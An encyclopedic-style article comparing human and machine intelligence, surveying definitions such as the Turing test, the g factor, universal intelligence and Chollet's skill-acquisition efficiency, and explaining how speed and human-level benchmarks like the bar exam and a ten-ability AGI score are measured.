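# Human intelligence as the benchmark for artificial intelligence, and the comparison of thinking speeds

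## What the comparison between human and machine intelligence involves

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what ordinarily takes human intelligence, such as holding a conversation, translating a contract or diagnosing an illness. People therefore tend to judge these machines by whether they are as intelligent as a human. Many also say that machines think thousands or millions of times faster than brains do. Both comparisons treat several different things as one. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic much faster than a person but cannot hold a conversation.

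A person multiplying 4,738 by 6,295 with pencil and paper works out sixteen single-digit products, adds up four rows of figures and arrives at 29,825,710 after a minute or two. A calculator displays the same number almost at once. Yet nobody calls the calculator more intelligent than the person, even though arithmetic was once skilled work. During the Second World War, "computer" was a job title for skilled arithmeticians, as Pothos and Widdows note in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025). Even among people, quick mental arithmetic is a weak guide to intelligence. Gauss, Euler and von Neumann were gifted calculators, but most first-rate mathematicians calculate no better than good accountants, according to an essay on calculating prodigies in The New York Review of Books.

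The case turns on the difference between speed and capability. Capability means which problems a system can solve, and how reliably, when time is not the limit. On the multiplication the person and the calculator have the same capability, since both get the right answer, and only their speed differs. On nearly everything else the person is ahead. A person can work out why a shopkeeper wanted the product, notice that the order looks too large and ring the supplier. The calculator will do none of that, however long anyone waits. (Speed and capability do meet at deadlines. Someone who would need a century to do the sums behind tomorrow's weather forecast cannot, in any useful sense, make the forecast.)

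Discussions of human and machine intelligence rely on three claims, often without separating them. One is that human intelligence is the standard for AI. The field's vocabulary reflects this claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, defines AI in its glossary by reference to tasks that typically require human intelligence.

The comparison also involves the claim that machines think far faster than people. Some people expect a technological singularity, a point at which accelerating technology transforms human life. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) summarizes their argument that silicon has a large speed advantage over the brain and that this advantage doubles about every two years. Pothos and Widdows likewise say that artificial agents have an edge over humans in essentially all processing characteristics, including speed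 and memory.

The remaining claim, from biology, is that intelligence is what makes a species succeed. Pothos and Widdows observe that humans are not the fastest or toughest animals, but surpass every other creature in culture, technology and science. This can easily lead to the idea that the more intelligent side wins, and then to the idea that a more intelligent machine would win against humans. Both ideas depend heavily on what counts as winning. Evolutionary success means how well a lineage does by a specified measure, such as how long it persists, how many individuals or species it contains, or its total biomass.

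### Intelligence and the scale from insect to machine

No single definition of intelligence has won general agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) treat it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call an intelligence more general the broader its range of goals and environments. Caltech's public explainer *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?* gives a similar definition as a common one. As a working definition, intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. A calculator does not meet this definition because it achieves only one kind of goal, and only when someone presses its keys.

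Psychologists who study differences between people usually start from test scores instead. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the g factor is the statistical factor that accounts for this correlation. It describes a pattern across a population of test-takers, whereas the working definition applies to any system with goals, including an animal or a program.

The most familiar distinction within AI is between narrow AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform a wide range of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was narrow AI because it could only play chess. Most definitions of AGI refer to human ability, but they differ over how much of it the system has to match. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines AGI as a hypothetical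 system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind, the AI company, requires this only for "most" cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's view that the notion of AGI has no intrinsic tie to human beings, and that researchers concentrate on the human version because it gives them a concrete target to test against.

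"Human-level" means performing about as well as a particular group of people on a particular set of tasks, and the phrase has no definite meaning until both are named. A translation program might do better than a tourist with a phrasebook and worse than a court interpreter, and so be at human level for one comparison and below it for the other. Hendrycks and colleagues measure abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have. They leave out the combined knowledge of all such individuals and the specialised know-how that employers pay for, and call the result human-level AI as opposed to "economy-level" AI. AI can also be measured against the time people take to do tasks. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. A time horizon of one hour at 50% means that the system succeeds about half the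 time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the system itself may take more or less time.

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual definition in a 2014 book, but the idea is older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

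These terms fit together most easily if intelligence is a single quantity, like height. A common picture is a line with an insect near the bottom, then a mouse, a chimpanzee and a human, with empty space above the human for machines. The online essay *why so much variance in human intelligence* calls this "the standard Bostrom/Yudkowsky graph", after Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Bostrom's account, a machine starts far below the human baseline, reaches it, later matches the combined intellect of all humanity, and finally reaches "strong superintelligence", vastly beyond that. Narrow AI is below humans on this line, even when it beats them at its own task, because its range of abilities is so small.

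Placing intelligences on a single line ranks their abilities but does not show how quickly anything moves along it. Still, claims that intelligence is growing exponentially assume such an ordering, because without one there is no single quantity to grow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the ordering is arbitrary, and the dispute is relevant to every use of the phrase "human-level".

### Four things called speed

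"Faster" is as problematic a term as "intelligent", because people use it for at least four quantities that have different units and can vary independently.

| Sense of speed | What it measures | Typical unit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | How often one component, such as a transistor or a neuron, can change its state | Changes per second (hertz) |
| Latency | The time from the start of one piece of work to its result | Seconds |
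| Throughput | The amount of work finished per second, including all work that goes on in parallel | Answers, words or arithmetic steps per second |
| Experience needed | How much practice or data a learner needs before it can do something new | Examples, hours or words |

Fast components do not guarantee a fast result, though the boldest claims about machine speed usually start from the fact that chips switch much more often than neurons fire. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a blog post, describes an imaginary child whose gaming computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one inside the game. The computer's processor runs at billions of cycles a second, but her calculator manages only a couple of operations a second because almost all of the switching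 goes into running the game.

When a system does more than one thing at a time, its throughput cannot be worked out from its latency alone. If it works on *N* jobs at once and each takes *L* seconds, its throughput is *N*/*L* jobs per second. A service that handles 100 questions at a time and takes 20 seconds over each one finishes five answers every second, but each person still waits 20 seconds. Chip makers generally advertise throughput, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip rated at a trillion FLOP/s performs many of these steps in parallel, so the rating is not enough to work out how long a given calculation will take from start to finish.

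The amount of experience a learner needs concerns how a system acquires an ability, not how it uses one. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his account of intelligence on this quantity. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) explains that he treats skill as the output of intelligence, and intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) justifies considering efficiency on the grounds that the person with the most skills may simply have had the most time to learn them. The same paper suggests dividing the speed of skill acquisition by the amount of experience, prior knowledge and built-in structure that the learner needed. Two students who play chess equally well would then score differently if one had played fifty games and the other five thousand, regardless of how quickly they move the pieces.

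### Serial and parallel work

Whether more workers or chips finish a job sooner depends on how much of it has to happen in order. A serial step cannot begin until the previous one has finished. Parallel steps don't depend on each other, so several workers can do them at the same time.

Working alone, a baker needs 200 minutes to make twelve loaves: 10 to mix the dough, 90 for it to rise, 60 to shape the loaves at 5 minutes each, and 40 to bake them all together. With five helpers, shaping takes 10 minutes and the bread is ready after 150. With eleven helpers, it is ready after 145. More helpers would save no more time, because each loaf already has one person shaping it and the dough still has to rise before anyone can start. A second kitchen with its own crew and oven would double the throughput to twenty-four loaves, but no loaf would be ready any earlier. To cut the time further, the baker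 has to shorten a serial step, for instance by using a faster yeast.

Brains and computers both do a great deal in parallel, and both face some tasks in which each step needs the result of the last. A single figure for "thinking speed" does not distinguish between how much a system does in parallel and how fast it completes sequential steps.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text. It handles text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word by the rough estimate in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model processes the tokens of the user's request in parallel but produces its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model needs one full pass through its network for each, as *Mind the Delay* (2026) describes. A 75-word answer is about 100 tokens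 long and so takes about 100 serial steps. The time to generate an answer therefore grows in proportion to its length, which *Optimus* (2026) treats as a basic limit of the method. Models that use an alternative method called diffusion can depart from this strict order.

Users of a language model wait for the first token and then for each later one, two latencies that *Crossflow* (2026) distinguishes. If the first token takes one second and each later one takes 0.02 seconds, a 100-token answer takes about three seconds. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) explains that generating a single token at a time leaves much of a chip idle, so operators usually process many users' requests together. A machine that serves 50 people at the rate above generates 2,500 tokens a second, while each person still receives 50 a second. Reasoning models also generate tokens for the intermediate steps they work through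 before answering, which OpenAI counts as output even though the user does not see them as answer text. Even a one-word reply can therefore require a very long series of tokens, generated one after another.

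## Definitions of intelligence that do and do not depend on humans

The working definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, does not mention people, but other definitions use people as the standard. No experiment could prove one definition true and the rest false. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) borrows criteria for choosing between them from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar confusion over the word "probability". Carnap wanted a definition to stay fairly close to ordinary usage, use exact terms, lead to laws and measurements, and be simple. Chen's example of a bad definition of intelligence is the time someone takes to run 100 metres. It is exact and easy to test, but hardly anyone means running speed when they call a person intelligent. A definition can still improve on ordinary usage,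 as happened when zoologists stopped calling whales fish.

### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in place of a definition. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing reasoned that nobody would then have grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

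Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, an online service that recruits paid participants. Interrogators had five minutes to message a person and an AI system side by side, then said which one they thought was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. The figures below show how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

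| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing a character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no character | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The character was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops, seldom writes more than a few words and does not claim to know much about the world. GPT-4.5 did far worse without it, although its abilities were the same. If interrogators had seen no difference between GPT-4.5 and a person, they would have picked it as the human about half the time. With the character, they picked it 73% of the time, so they did notice a difference and took it for a sign of humanity.

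How the interrogators judged witnesses helps to explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen argue that stylistic tricks cannot fully explain the results, because to win any game the machine had to seem more human than an actual person. That is a fair point, but half of all games ran to eight messages or fewer, and Jones and Bergen suggest making the test harder with longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct verdicts. They conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly measure intelligence.

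Replying too quickly counts against a machine in the Turing test. To imitate reading and typing, Jones and Bergen delayed each reply by one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character in the reply and 0.03 seconds per character in the previous message. A 30-character reply to a 30-character message therefore took about eleven seconds, plus a random pause to imitate thought, however quickly the model produced it.

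Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe two older objections. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in an impossibly large table. It would pass, yet few people would call it intelligent. Other critics argue that an intelligent machine could fail, since it would have to fake typing errors and pretend to be bad at arithmetic. People can fail too. In one contest a judge took a human for a machine on the grounds that nobody could know so much about Shakespeare. In an earlier experiment, Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had interrogators talk to one partner at a time, and they judged real people to be human only 67% of the time. (The figure for GPT-4 was 54%.)

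*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) keeps Turing's idea of indistinguishability but doesn't require a comparison with humans. It defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more examples of it. A system qualifies if a chosen set of judges cannot distinguish its output from the originals by more than a tolerance, ε. This becomes Turing's test when the concept is human conversation and the judges are people. Pigeons do well if the concept is correctly labelled slides of breast tissue, because they can learn in 15 to 30 days to spot cancer with up to 95% accuracy. The definition is broad enough to include a species producing offspring, which Ng accepts as an expression of intelligence. A photocopier would also score perfectly unless the judges checked for copying.

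### The g factor

Psychologists who use the g factor start from differences between people. Charles Spearman proposed the factor early in the twentieth century, after finding that scores correlated even between seemingly unrelated tests. In the simplest version, a person's score on each test is the sum of two parts, one due to *g* and one specific to that test. A test's loading is the strength of its link with *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings.

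This lets psychologists calculate loadings from correlations. Suppose that scores on vocabulary and number series correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and mental rotation at 0.48, and number series and mental rotation at 0.42. The square of the loading for vocabulary is then 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives loadings of 0.7 for number series and 0.6 for mental rotation. So *g* accounts for 64% of the variation in vocabulary scores, 49% for number series and 36% for mental rotation. Real test batteries are longer and their correlations never fit exactly, so psychologists use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds the loadings that fit the correlations best.

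Pothos and Widdows report that scores on intelligence tests predict academic success, job performance and how long people live. Psychologists still disagree about what underlying abilities the scores reflect. Louis Thurstone favored seven separate abilities, including verbal fluency and perceptual speed, while John Carroll later arranged general and specific abilities in a hierarchy. The more timed tests a battery includes, the more speed affects the score. Some researchers go further and explain intelligence itself by how fast people process information.

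None of this carries over automatically to machines. Factor analysis needs a population of test-takers, and there is no obvious population of machines. A calculator, a chess program and a translation program would each excel at one test and fail the others, so they would show no general factor. A set of language models that differed mainly in size might show a strong one, but it would largely reflect how much computing had gone into each model. The IQ scale has a related problem, because a score gives a person's position relative to a group, with 100 as the average. Legg and Hutter point out that some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the average machine changes whenever the technology does.

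Intelligence tests also rely on the assumption that the test taker has not spent years learning to do only one task, such as completing a series of shapes. This is usually true of people, but a program may have no other ability. In the 1960s, the program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests because its developer had worked out a method for solving them and written it into the code.

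Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue against looking for a single hidden quality in language models. They compare models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. A model that scores higher on one doesn't necessarily score higher on the other. This is evidence against the view that one factor drives all performance, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because voters may prefer an answer for its tone.

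Dhar and colleagues would measure generality instead of intelligence, by averaging a system's performance over a range of tasks and looking at how its success declines as tasks get harder. They also propose a single number for generality, which is high when a system's successes lie close together on the scale of difficulty. If one system solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, and another solves everything up to difficulty 10, their formula gives the weaker system a generality about eleven times as high. The number therefore means little without the average performance, which itself depends on how much each task counts.

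### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter offer a way to settle how much each task counts without asking what matters to humans. They started by condensing about 70 existing definitions into one sentence, on which the working definition here depends, and then turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program. At each turn it receives an observation and a reward, and then chooses an action.
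- $\mu$ (mu) is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
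- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its expected rewards.

One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but if the coins were biased, a good player would eventually notice and change the guess. Chess is another environment, and so is any puzzle or job that someone can express as actions, observations and rewards.

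Here is how the sum works for two agents if there are only three environments.

| Complexity *K* | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.239** | **0.195** |

A ranks as more intelligent, even though B does far better in two of the three environments. About 94% of A's score comes from the simplest environment. With equal weights, B would average 0.77 and A 0.40.

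Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers, but gives 58 as the next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for using the razor, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to do the same. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The argument does have a gap, because the razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and it does not obviously follow that skill in simple environments should count for more.

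The definition distinguishes narrow from general ability. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the chess program, with a very basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. Nine times out of ten the learner repeats the action that has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, yet it has the higher universal intelligence because it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment. Humans have no special place on this scale. Legg and Hutter do not know where a person would rank, and they suggest that people might not do especially well against some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses.

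A definition that does not depend on humans still involves an arbitrary choice, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter call the computer that runs these programs the reference machine. Switching to another reference machine changes each *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two, but that can be enough to reverse a ranking. If a new reference machine made the simplest environment in the example one bit longer and the most complex one bit shorter, the values of *K* would be 3, 4 and 5, and B would lead by 0.147 to 0.128. Legg and Hutter expect such effects to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple, but they admit that they have no elegant solution.

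Nobody can calculate the score exactly, either. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. The perfect agent, which Hutter named AIXI, is uncomputable for the same reason, so no one can build it. Legg and Hutter see their formula as a definition, which a practical test could approximate by trying an agent in a large random sample of environments.

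An agent's score in this scheme does not depend on how long it thinks. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits for as long as the agent needs, so an agent that takes a century over each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a millisecond. Learning slowly does lower the score, because an agent that needs fifty turns to discover a rule misses the reward it could have collected in the meantime.

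### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by performance because developers can raise a program's performance by giving it more practice. His example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its opening to the public, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet argues that with unlimited practice data, even a program that matches each new situation to the nearest one in its memory could master any video game, but it would still be useless at anything else.

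François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. The formal version separates the learner from the "skill program" it writes. During training, the learner tries a task, gets feedback and writes a program for it. The examiner then freezes the program and tests it on new situations. The program's score measures skill, while the learner's intelligence depends on how little knowledge and experience it needed to write the program. Chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person, who has to learn the game with the same general abilities used for everything else, but a chess program may have acquired its skill in another way.

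The definition still depends on humans through the choice of tasks. Chollet does not believe in intelligence that applies to every possible problem, and he thinks human intelligence is much less general than people suppose. People can't easily multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads or plan well more than a few years ahead. They are good at puzzles about fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse at them in three, and almost unable to solve them in four. They are close to perfect at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than someone who always moves to the farthest remaining point.

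Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. Scores on tests of running, swimming and throwing would all correlate, so there would be a physical *g* factor. The human body copes with far more than the savanna it evolved in, but it would die at once on Venus or in the deep ocean. The "No Free Lunch" theorem supports the general point, since it shows that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. Calling one method more intelligent therefore requires giving some problems more weight than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, while Chollet's definition of human-like intelligence gives more weight to tasks relevant to human life.

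To compare machines with people fairly, he would also give both the same starting knowledge. He takes his list of that knowledge from a theory in developmental psychology, which holds that infants are born with basic ideas about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. His benchmark, ARC, consists of grid puzzles that need only these ideas. He concedes that psychologists have not settled exactly what people know at birth, which leaves an important quantity in his definition uncertain.

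Elapsed time is not one of the three things the definition controls for. Chollet discusses efficiency in time, computing and energy under a separate heading, and he thinks a fair test should avoid tasks in which a machine benefits from fast reactions. The definition takes into account the amount of practice, regardless of how quickly the system completes it, so a program that played 45,000 years of Dota in an afternoon would still have had 45,000 years of experience.

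Critics accept that learning efficiently is part of intelligence but doubt that it is all of it. *On a measure of intelligence*, for example, calls such efficiency one manifestation of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach could measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle, and notes that his definition leaves open whether a system that only responds to prompts could fully qualify as intelligent. Ng separates how well a system performs from how efficiently it reached that level, using the example of a language model whose internal settings no longer change. In his view it cannot learn, yet it may answer every question in some field correctly, so he calls it intelligent in that field. (His example is imperfect, since such a model can still use new information in the prompt.) Similarly, few people would say that a surgeon's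 skill had nothing to do with intelligence just because the surgeon, at the end of a long career, had become slow to pick up new techniques.

### Definitions that include limited time

Some researchers think intelligence only makes sense where time is short. The AI researcher Pei Wang defined it in 1995 as adapting to an environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition that Legg and Hutter include in their survey. Time is one of these resources. An ambulance dispatcher, for example, has to choose a hospital within seconds without knowing how bad the injuries are, and a perfect choice worked out by the next morning would be useless. On Wang's view, intelligence is the ability to cope with such shortages, and a machine with complete knowledge and endless time would not need it. Humans are one case among many, because all brains and computers face shortages.

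Legg and Hutter consider it either superfluous or wrong to include limited resources as a condition in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if every real system has limited resources, there is no need to state this in the definition. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human with its much smaller brain, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human.

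The rat example is a good argument against confusing intelligence with efficient use of resources. The claim that a definition need not mention limits is less convincing, because all systems have limits and those limits differ. Under a definition that ignores time, a dispatcher who decides in ten seconds counts as no more intelligent than one who takes ten hours to make the same decisions.

Building time into a test is difficult. José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, which Legg and Hutter describe, asks people or programs to continue series of letters such as *a, d, g, j*. It grades the difficulty of each series by Levin complexity, which adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs. A 20-bit program that runs for about a million steps scores 40, while a 30-bit program that finishes in 16 steps scores 34 and so counts as simpler. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity,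 Levin complexity is computable. But it counts only the time needed to generate the puzzle, not the time the test-taker spends on it.

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test that limits the test-taker's time. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. It presents a series of interactive environments and adjusts their difficulty to how well the test-taker is doing. They wanted it to work for any system, biological or artificial, and on any time scale from very slow to very fast.

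Any fixed time limit makes the score depend partly on hardware. A program that needs 100 seconds to solve a problem fails if the limit is 60 seconds. On a chip that runs it twice as fast, it needs 50 seconds and passes, although its method is the same. It has become more intelligent if intelligence belongs to the whole working system, as definitions that include time imply, but not if intelligence belongs to the method alone.

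After reviewing six kinds of definition, Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Accuracy alone might not depend on speed, but a prediction brings little benefit if it comes too late to act on.

### What the definitions disagree about

| Definition | Breadth | Learning | Time | Likeness to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
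| Turing's test | Anything an interrogator asks about | Not necessary | Quick replies give a machine away | Decides the result |
| g factor | The tests in the battery | Depends on the tests | Counts in timed tests | Describes people who take tests |
| Universal intelligence | All computable environments, with most weight on simple ones | Helps, and fewer turns are better | Does not count | Irrelevant |
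| Skill-acquisition efficiency | A stated range of tasks | Decides the result | Practice counts, seconds do not | Sets the tasks and starting knowledge |
| Time-limited definitions | Varies | Necessary for Wang | Counts | Irrelevant |

People who hold these positions would disagree about whether Block's look-up table is intelligent, even if they knew everything it could do. If the table contained the best response to every situation in an enormous range of environments, it would pass Turing's test, provided that it also included human typing errors. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would have very high universal intelligence, and they say that they do not care how it works. For Chollet it would have no intelligence, because it acquires no skills and its makers supplied everything it knows. Wang would also have reason to exclude it, since it never runs short of knowledge.

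Likeness to humans is harder to remove from the idea of intelligence than the formal definitions suggest. Chollet observes that people are reluctant to see intelligence in anything unlike themselves. They may come to accept it in animals that use tools or something like language, because they can relate to such behaviour, but not in the camouflage of an octopus, which is also complex and adaptable. Markets and biological evolution arguably achieve goals across a wide range of environments too, but hardly anyone calls them intelligent, and Chollet attributes this to their not being enough like people. Anyone who adopts the working definition must either accept that a stock market may be intelligent or name something it lacks other than a resemblance to a person.

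## How human-level performance is measured, and where the measure fails

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in about the top 10% of test-takers. American law graduates generally have to pass this exam before they can practise, so the score could be used to argue that the model was as good as a young lawyer. Such a claim takes four steps: choosing the tasks, choosing the people to compare the machine with, scoring both sides, and combining the scores into a verdict. A different choice at any step can change the verdict.

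GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam depended heavily on which test-takers it was compared with, even though its answers were the same. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), found that the top-10% figure relied on candidates who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 did better than about 62% of people taking the exam for the first time, but only about 48% of those who passed.

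The bar exam uses written questions because examiners can set and mark them fairly cheaply, although much of a lawyer's work is talking to clients and finding out what happened. Human candidates work from memory over two days, while a model can finish much sooner and its training data may include a great deal of law. The score doesn't account for either difference. GPT-4's performance was also more uneven than its overall score suggests. On the essays, it did better than only about 15% of the people who passed, so its multiple-choice answers must have raised the total.

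### Tests designed for people

An exam that tests people well can be a poor test of machines. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as the constructs they measure. Psychologists call a test valid when its scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure, and validity depends on who is taking the test. A driving examiner doesn't check whether a candidate can tell a plastic bag from a dog, because anyone old enough to drive can do that, but somebody has to check whether a self-driving car can. Similarly, the bar exam leaves out nearly all the abilities that law graduates share, such as remembering what a client said a few days earlier.

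Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about IQ tests. Language models already score above the human average on some of them, but this does not establish that they have human-level general intelligence. In people, solving such puzzles may correlate with a wider set of abilities, but a correlation within one species gives little reason to expect the same abilities in a machine that solves the puzzles.

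A machine may also have had far more practice than any person. Chollet's ARC grid puzzles represent each colour by a number. When the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests, gave some to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning used the correct numbers for the colours, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the numbering. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its latest benchmark, calls this strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions to catch this kind of preparation.

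Tests can underrate machines as well. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no marks for questions about letters, such as which letter is missing from "do_r". They attributed this to the model processing text as tokens instead of individual letters. Failing such a question would suggest serious trouble with reading in a person, but GPT-4 could read and summarise an article.

### Percentiles and the ten-ability definition

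Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) specifies which people a system is compared with. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those with the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with people who are fluent in English. Morris and colleagues rate narrow and general systems separately. They placed Deep Blue at the virtuoso level for a narrow task and ChatGPT, at the time, at the emerging level for general ability. The scale is a clear way to rate a system on one task, but rating general ability also requires a list of tasks, which they left open.

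Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI using a list of human mental abilities. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of these abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that one version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and that the new definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones. Each of the remaining ten is worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

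| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
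| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Speed counts for as much as mathematics and is measured by ten tests worth 1% each, including reading, writing, simple arithmetic, reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. Both models scored only on reading, writing and arithmetic, because GPT-4 lacked most of the necessary senses and GPT-5 was slow at handling images and sound. GPT-5 also often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. A language model can write much faster than any typist but can still score only 1% for writing. Because this definition treats speed as part of intelligence, a system that solved every problem correctly but took an hour over each would score at most 90% and would not count as AGI.

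Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice. If knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning counted for 20% each, and the other six abilities shared the remaining 20%, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 79%. If the three memory abilities counted for 20% each and the other seven shared 40%, it would fall to 44%. Adding the scores is also a choice, and multiplying them would give both models zero because neither can store long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% could still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

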